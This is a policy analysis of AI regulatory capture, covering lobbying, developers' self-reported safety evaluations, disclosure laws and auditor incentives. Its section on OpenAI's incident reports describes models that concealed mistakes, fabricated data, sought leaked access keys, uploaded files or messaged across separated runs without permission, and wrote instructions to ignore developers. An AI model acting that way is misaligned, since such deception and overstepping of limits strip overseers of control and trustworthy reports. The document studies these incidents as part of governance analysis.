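Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes, and that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulatory outcomes. Yet they conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth" of regulatory capture and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. That conclusion needs evidence about outcomes, which a count of mechanisms in news articles cannot provide.

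### Comparing companies with other commenters

US agencies usually invite anyone to comment before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. The study used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared businesses with universities, government bodies, civil society groups and others.

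Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, their comments should have cited more of it than others did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to control what regulators know.

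However, the study would miss some kinds of information overload. Tran and colleagues removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns and ignored reports attached to comments, either of which a company could use to overwhelm an agency. They also counted only what commenters supplied and did not examine what agencies did with it.

The earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite on that question points in different directions. Work by Susan Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text.

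### Weaker rules or higher barriers

People who worry about capture in AI disagree about what companies want. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study thought companies wanted weak rules or none, and the arguments that Birhane and colleagues recorded all suggest the same. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* extends this criticism to AI safety policy, arguing that concern about existential risk brought governments closer to the technology industry and led mostly to voluntary, industry-led efforts.

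The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects large developers to seek strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. It relies on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", which takes its name from bans on alcohol sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. R Street compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists and established developers to the bootleggers, and says the campaigners may be entirely sincere.

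R Street identifies competition as a motive for regulatory capture. Five or six companies have taken turns holding the technical lead, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A developer whose profits are under pressure might welcome a costly rule if it hurt rivals more. This weakens one objection from the 2024 interviews, since developers now have a market to protect.

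The most often cited example of industry influence is the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the US Senate in May 2023. He proposed an agency that would license the development of large models and require them to pass safety tests before release. A commentator on the economics website Econlib sees the proposal as an attempt to limit the number of competitors by government order.

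Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, describes the injustices that captured safety rules could create, and criticises several proposed remedies. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. A company that blocks a proposed regulation does not obviously fit this definition, but it would fit Wei and colleagues' if the public lost out, so some of the disagreement is about what "capture" means.

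*Law Proofing the Future* also cites the risk of capture in its broader case against laws written for particular technologies. It favours letting courts apply existing law on negligence, fraud and consumer protection, which would leave developers open to lawsuits. R Street prefers private governance, in which competing organisations set rules for developers and lose business if their assurances prove unreliable. But self-regulation in place of law is one of the outcomes that Wei and colleagues' experts feared. R Street also cites credit-rating agencies as a model for private governance, and these agencies are paid by the borrowers whose debt they rate.

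R Street offers a motive but names no AI law that large developers secured to shut out rivals. It also claims that a coalition of campaigners and industry produces the same result as direct lobbying. But a safety law can favour large companies even if they opposed it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that heavy compliance costs can unintentionally entrench large developers, because only they can afford to comply. Such a law might be bad, but it would not be a case of capture unless industry had influenced it.

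Both readings can also be true, at different times or of different rules. OpenAI's chief executive had proposed licences, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes later warnings from the company that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then avoid new spending while their competitors had to pay to catch up. Such a rule would be too weak to improve the large companies' own conduct.

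### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two readings lead to different predictions about how companies behave and what happens after a law takes effect.

| Evidence | If companies mainly want weaker rules | If large developers want barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying over which models a law covers | Large developers try to narrow it until their own models escape | Large developers try to widen it to include smaller rivals |
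| Positions of large and small companies | Both oppose strict rules | Large companies support them and small ones object |
| Public and private positions | Large developers support rules in public and resist them in private | Large developers support rules in both |
| After the law takes effect | Large developers change little | Fewer new companies enter the market |

The available evidence fits the view that AI companies want weaker regulation better than the view that they want regulation that keeps out small rivals. A European interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the AI Act's computing-power threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The California and New York laws on frontier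 AI also place their main duties on the largest developers, so these laws are poorly suited to keeping out small rivals.

However, this evidence is thin. Mistral lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act with the help of a former French minister, but a smaller company would resist costly rules under either reading. It is also too early to tell whether most AI laws discourage competitors.

To prove that companies got what they wanted, researchers would need more than clear evidence of the companies' aims. They would need to match private requests with successive drafts of a rule, check whether officials had other reasons for each change, and compare the result with similar provisions that companies did not try to change. Researchers can obtain some of the necessary documents. For example, Birhane and colleagues cite a study by Gorwa and colleagues that used freedom of information requests to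 trace lobbying.

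## Studies of what developers report about their own models

Officials learn much of what they know about a frontier model from documents its developer wrote. The best known is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Most of the tests in it are self-reported evaluations, meaning the developer designed them, ran them and reported the results.

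### From a test to a report

A developer first chooses which risks to look for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI moved out of the framework. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are the same four risks that signatories must assess under the EU's Code of Practice, so rules can narrow a developer's choice of risks.

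Nobody can safely test a model by having it help build a real weapon, so developers use substitutes such as virology questions or practice hacking exercises. They have to judge how well a substitute predicts real danger. They also set the threshold, the score at which they will treat a model as dangerous.

Whoever runs the test must also choose the prompts, tools, computing time and number of attempts. A model that refuses to answer because of its safety training gets a low score even if it could answer correctly. A developer can avoid this by testing a version without the refusals.

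The developer then has to interpret the results, such as by deciding which matters more when a model beats most human experts on written questions but fails at a longer practical task. Finally, the developer writes the report and chooses how much of this to include. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell how the earlier choices affected it.

### One model, two conclusions

Suppose a developer has 100 practice hacking tasks and will treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least half of them. Assume that the model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. If the developer allows k attempts per task, the model should solve a share of

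1 − 0.7^k.

The model's success rate is 30% with one attempt, 51% with two and 66% with three. A developer that allows one attempt will therefore report the model as well below the threshold, while a developer that allows three will report it as dangerous. The right number of attempts depends on the attack. Several are realistic for a criminal who can fail unnoticed and with little loss, because he will keep trying. A single-attempt test is more realistic for someone who gets only one chance.

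The choice of tools or threshold can also reverse the conclusion. If access to a debugger raises the model's chance of succeeding on the first attempt from 30% to 55%, the model passes a 50% threshold. If the threshold were 25%, the model would have counted as dangerous even without the debugger.

How a developer combines scores also matters. *MERCI Cards* (2026) gives a real example, though not from frontier safety testing. An AI system that wrote reports on statistical evidence had an average score of 0.92, but it would have failed on two of the qualities tested, comparing methods and explaining limitations, if each quality had required at least 0.80. The team had not set any minimums in advance, although its own framework calls for this so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit the result.

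### What developers must file or publish

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers of these models to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories give the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, documents its tests and safeguards, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Officials can use the samples to check whether the developer graded answers sensibly, but five are too few to verify an overall score.

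The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public may see only a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request further information, demand access to a model or order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

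California's SB 53 relies more on publication. An analysis by the California Legislature describes three main duties. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as the transparency report.

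According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The final law keeps this approach. Because a developer can break the law by departing from its own framework, and a vague framework is much harder to violate than a strict one, companies have a reason to promise less.

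New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
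| Permitted redactions | Almost none in the version for the AI Office | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Similar to California's |
| What officials can check | Samples of test results, further information, the model itself | Published documents and confidential filings | Published documents and filings |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

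SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test models. Developers that redact a published document must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. These requirements would help the state attorney general in a later court case but do little to help an official reading the document today.

An incident notice can also be very short. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists its required contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. According to a second analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. Near misses in those categories therefore stay out of the state's records. The change reduced the burden on developers, but that alone does not make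 it regulatory capture.

### Late and missing reports

Several developers released models in 2025 before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March, describing it as experimental, and published a short model card three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

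None of these releases broke SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which replaces OpenAI's reason for omitting the GPT-4.1 card with a measurable test. But a developer still has to judge when it has modified an existing model "substantially" enough to need a new report.

A complete report can also reveal a possible violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law. The group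 could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and its report on the model, but the dispute was about the meaning of a rule that OpenAI had written for itself.

### Scores for frameworks and reports

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators, and drew on public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, C+, followed by Google DeepMind with a C. The other five received a D or D−. The grades cover more than reporting, including governance and plans for controlling much more capable systems, so a low grade may not mean that a company's reports are poor.

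Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, looked only at safety frameworks, scoring 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall came from omitting practices that at least one competitor already followed. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or said what capabilities would make them pause development. The lack of a reliable way to estimate such risks could explain the missing numbers, but it would not explain the missing conditions for a pause.

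In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators, including training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the fall may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that companies can disclose this much, although IBM does not build the most capable models and may have fewer secrets to protect.

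Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared how 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 183 later evaluations, mostly by outsiders, covered social effects such as bias and environmental damage. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly but could not supply facts that only the developer had, such as the origin of training data. In interviews, developers' staff said such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped sell the product or the law required them, which supports making disclosure a legal duty.

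All four studies give credit for what companies disclose, so a company can improve its score by writing more without testing any better. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, which it calls "safetywashing".

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, is meant to make rigour easier to judge. It covers chemical and biological tests and asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they prompted and equipped the model, how human experts performed, and how the results affected their decision. A reader could use this information to spot the single-attempt problem in the hacking example, but could not use it to detect a test that the developer ran and left out of the report.

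### OpenAI's incident reports

In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI had signed the EU's Code, but The Next Web notes that the episode did not clearly fit the Code's categories of security breach or serious harm.

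On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six other incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family added instructions to its own working summaries, including directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
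- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for leaked access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts, then made up the earnings data it had failed to find.
- Models uploaded files to public websites on two occasions without asking the user.
- Models exchanged messages through an internal software repository during training runs that were supposed to be separate.
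- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files.

Under the new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case to OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually involving third parties, take longer. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

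The reports contain embarrassing details that no outsider is likely to have found. At least one incident was reported late, since Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, almost a year before publication. OpenAI still decides which cases qualify and how quickly it must publish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats enforcement and the choice of who receives reports as separate parts of the design. OpenAI's framework has no outside enforcement, and the company has the final say on appeals.

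State law probably would not have required most of these disclosures. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Several of the six incidents involved deception, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether any met that condition. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. OpenAI hoped its approach would inform future standards and regulations. If regulators adopt that approach, they will gain a tested procedure but will also start from one company's view of what deserves reporting.

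### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He explained his decision in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, which was no longer safe with more capable models. He praised his former colleagues but thought the company moved too quickly between launches to take enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup and slow planning found in nuclear power plants.

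OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson knew how OpenAI produced its reports, so his criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's. But in Constantin's account, he criticizes how much care OpenAI took and does not claim that any report was false, and a report can be accurate even if the safety process it describes was rushed.

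### The case for self-reporting

Developers know their models best because they have the training records, can test early versions and can examine failures that never become public. A regulator that ignored their tests would therefore know less about the models. A White House official similarly argued to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies have the most expertise in AI.

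Self-reported evaluations can also go against the company's interest. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's tests of Astra, the model's written reasoning revealed much less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's had. Constantin adds that OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. These cases suggest that developers do not test only to reassure officials, but a few such cases do not show that companies report every unfavourable result.

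Publication also lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did. Outside auditors can look more closely if the developer gives them access. But readers of a published report can challenge only what is in it, and the wiki episode became known because the agents had left evidence on someone else's website.

False statements carry some legal risk. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that gives misleading information in response to a formal request. The threat of a fine should discourage outright lies, but it may also encourage lawyers to remove details that could later prove wrong. Henry Papadatos, the head of SaferAI, welcomed the companies' disclosures but told Curi that relying on their goodwill was not enough.

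### Poor reports and misled regulators

A poor public report does not prove that a company misled a regulator. The studies scored public documents, but the AI Office receives an almost complete version of each model report, so a company with a low score may have told the AI Office a great deal. OpenAI's admission about the wiki also concerned public disclosure and does not show what the company had told regulators.

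To show that a developer misled a regulator, an investigator would need the document the regulator received and evidence that the developer knew, or should have known, that it was misleading. None of the scoring studies tried to show this, and showing regulatory capture would require still more evidence.

An honest but incomplete report can still lead an official to underestimate a danger and leave a rule unenforced. The AI Office can test for this by requesting a larger sample of results and comparing it with the developer's conclusion. California's attorney general could compare a published report with the unredacted version and the company's internal test records, but probably only after the state had a reason to investigate.

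## Trials in other industries of auditors paid by the audited

An outside auditor can check what a company reports about itself, but the company often chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers have measured how this affects honesty in pollution control, bond ratings and vehicle testing. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

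### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the factory and the regulator. Under the rules' safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

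The system still worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator had so little faith in the reports that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The 240 control factories kept the old system. For the other 233, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

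- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

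Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of control factories, without telling the auditors that they might do so.

| | Control factories | Treated factories |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors reported as just within the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that were just within the limit when the colleges measured | 19% | 14% |

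"Just within" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Honest auditors could also have reported a cluster of readings in that range if factories had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if regulatory capture had produced a limit that factories could easily meet. The repeat readings ruled out both explanations, because at control factories 59% of the colleges' particle readings were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors'.

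The difference between the groups was not due to more honest auditors joining the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and those firms reported more violations at the factories they were randomly assigned to.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated factories than at control factories. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall reduction comes from a few very dirty control factories. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

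The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings up to 1.5 times the limit.

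Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the factories in the year before the trial, so it was not especially soft on industry. Enforcement failed largely because the regulator lacked reliable information. This fits the earlier game-theory result that a firm needs less sympathy from officials if it controls what they know.

### Why the parts of the package cannot be separated

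Every treated factory got all four changes, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment of auditors, central payment, repeat readings or accuracy bonuses. Testing each change separately would have required many more factories.

The parts also depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if a central pool paid them. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe from the factory. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

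Weaker evidence suggests that checking and bonuses mattered. Reported pollution at treated factories had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while the control group showed no such jump. This comparison was not randomised, because all the treated factories' auditors became eligible for bonuses at the same time. Also, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked at one control factory reported more accurately at others, presumably because they realised someone might check those too.

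Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the readings began colluding with auditors.

### Bond ratings after the issuer began to pay

A bond rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid the agencies for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the borrowers who issue the bonds, and Standard and Poor's did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems.

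*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before Standard and Poor's began charging issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose by an average of 20% of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The increase reduced the yield investors demanded by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

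Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out a general improvement in bond quality as the explanation. Ratings also rose only where the issuer probably paid a larger fee or had more to gain from a better rating, which made the conflict of interest greater. This pattern is hard to explain unless payment affected judgement.

However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change. One possible reason given in the paper is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. The two findings are compatible if payment by the issuer brought both better information and some leniency. AI auditors could face the same trade-off, because a developer may show more to an auditor it has hired than to one it has not.

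Investors who pay for credit ratings can also prefer a particular result. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings leaned towards what suited their investor clients, although less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Changing who pays can therefore replace one bias with another. A government that paid for AI audits might also want a particular result, for instance if it wanted a domestic model released.

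### Garages that compete for customers

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to perform them. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. A garage that passes a faulty car gives up some repair work but keeps a customer who may spend thousands of dollars there in later years.

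*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for differences between the cars and neighbourhoods. Since 7% of cars failed, each additional competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

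Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so something else about areas with many garages could have raised pass rates. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at cases where competition should not matter. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

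Competition also raised pass rates mainly where cheating was easy. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this resets the indicators that show whether the car has finished its self-checks. Cars from the 2000 model year or earlier could pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars were allowed only one. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A slightly stricter test therefore removed most of the effect of competition, even though customers still chose and paid the garage.

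Stricter limits may fail if the tester can still cheat. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change.

These results are a problem for R Street's proposal for competing private rule-setters. Competition rewards accuracy only if customers want accuracy, and car owners want their cars to pass. A developer may want an accurate private assessment of its model, but it also has reasons to prefer a favourable public one.

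### Public inspection of financial auditors

The energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that many people blame those fees, and Andersen's fear of losing the client, for the reckless accounting. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work and can impose fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the reform added oversight without removing the conflict of interest.

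*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once inspections began. An unexpected profit or loss should move a share price further if investors believe the figures. After the board began inspecting large American auditors, this response grew by almost 20% among their clients, relative to foreign companies on US exchanges whose auditors the board was not yet inspecting.

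Congress changed other accounting rules at about the same time, which could have affected the result. But the board first inspected smaller auditors at different times over three years, mostly after those changes, and Gipper and colleagues found a similar increase for those auditors. Their measure captures investors' confidence, which could rise even if audits did not improve. Two of the three researchers had held advisory or research posts at the board, although it did not fund the study.

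Studies of the auditors' own work also found improvements. Some foreign governments bar the board from inspecting their auditors, and *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared those auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed before inspections began.

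*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that auditors responded to bad inspection results by issuing more adverse opinions on clients' financial controls. Some of these opinions went to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so the auditors were not just being harsher with everyone. The auditors also charged higher fees.

The benefits of inspection depend on how often it happens. The board inspects auditors with more than 100 public clients every year and most others every three years. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* found that, among small and midsize auditors, those inspected yearly did better audits and charged more.

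Critics have called the board slow and secretive, and its own statistics cannot show whether they are right. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board's staff saw audit quality continue to improve in the 2025 inspections, but fewer deficiencies could mean better audits or less demanding inspectors. Changes in method can also make the figures harder to compare, and *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board's chair intends to revamp the programme. An inspector of auditors can itself be captured, so someone outside the board needs to be able to check its work.

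### How far the evidence applies to AI

An auditor that a frontier developer chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat did. Certification and rotation alone did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, so they are unlikely to be enough for AI.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. In Gujarat, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance, but in New York an additional competitor led garages to pass only about one in 100 cars that should have failed. These figures measure different things, and neither predicts how often an AI auditor would mislead the public.

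Pollution also has an agreed measure. If two technicians sample the same pipe by the same method, a large difference between their readings suggests that something is wrong. But two honest AI auditors could reach opposite conclusions because one gave the model more attempts or better tools, as in the hacking tests described earlier. A bonus for agreeing with a second auditor might reward both for using the same poor test.

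If an auditor had to record its prompts, tools and scoring rules, a second auditor could still repeat the test on a stored copy of the model. This would in some ways be easier than checking a factory, whose pollution changes from day to day. Repeating the test would expose invented results, but it would not show whether the first auditor had tested for the right danger.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI. The trial could draw on dozens of certified audit firms, and more wanted to take part than it needed. Few auditors have the skill to test frontier models, and some may have worked before for the developer they are assigned to audit. Each developer could also provide a large share of an auditor's income, so losing one client would hurt more.

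An AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, which makes frequent rotation expensive. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have to learn a lot about a client. However, Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before.

The PCAOB's record suggests that inspection can improve audits even when clients still pay for them, which makes it relevant to proposals for an AI audit oversight board. But PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with established accounting and auditing standards. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit systems they surveyed in other industries had specific standards, while the scope and standards of AI audits were often unclear. Without agreed standards for AI audits, inspectors could check whether auditors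 had kept proper records and avoided conflicts of interest, but would struggle to judge whether their conclusions were sound.

Governments often do more of the auditing themselves where risks are uncertain and claims are expensive to verify. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, found this pattern in nine audit systems in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave much of the work on company governance and security to private auditors under public oversight. Their study compares who does the auditing and does not measure which system works best, so it is weaker evidence for this division of labour than the Gujarat trial is for changing auditors' incentives.

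Honest audits also need someone to act on them. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because they could lose their electricity if an auditor reported their pollution truthfully. An honest report on a dangerous AI model would have less effect where the developer faces no legal penalty and can decide for itself what to do next.

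## Auditors chosen by AI developers

Frontier developers choose their own auditors, much as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose outside evaluators to work inside their companies, and some of those evaluators published the terms they had accepted. The arrangements differ in who pays, what the evaluators can see and what they can publish.

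### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators continuously. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where some regulators station supervisors inside banks.

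Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms for the first team, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports. It cannot veto the reports, as Boero also stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

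Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

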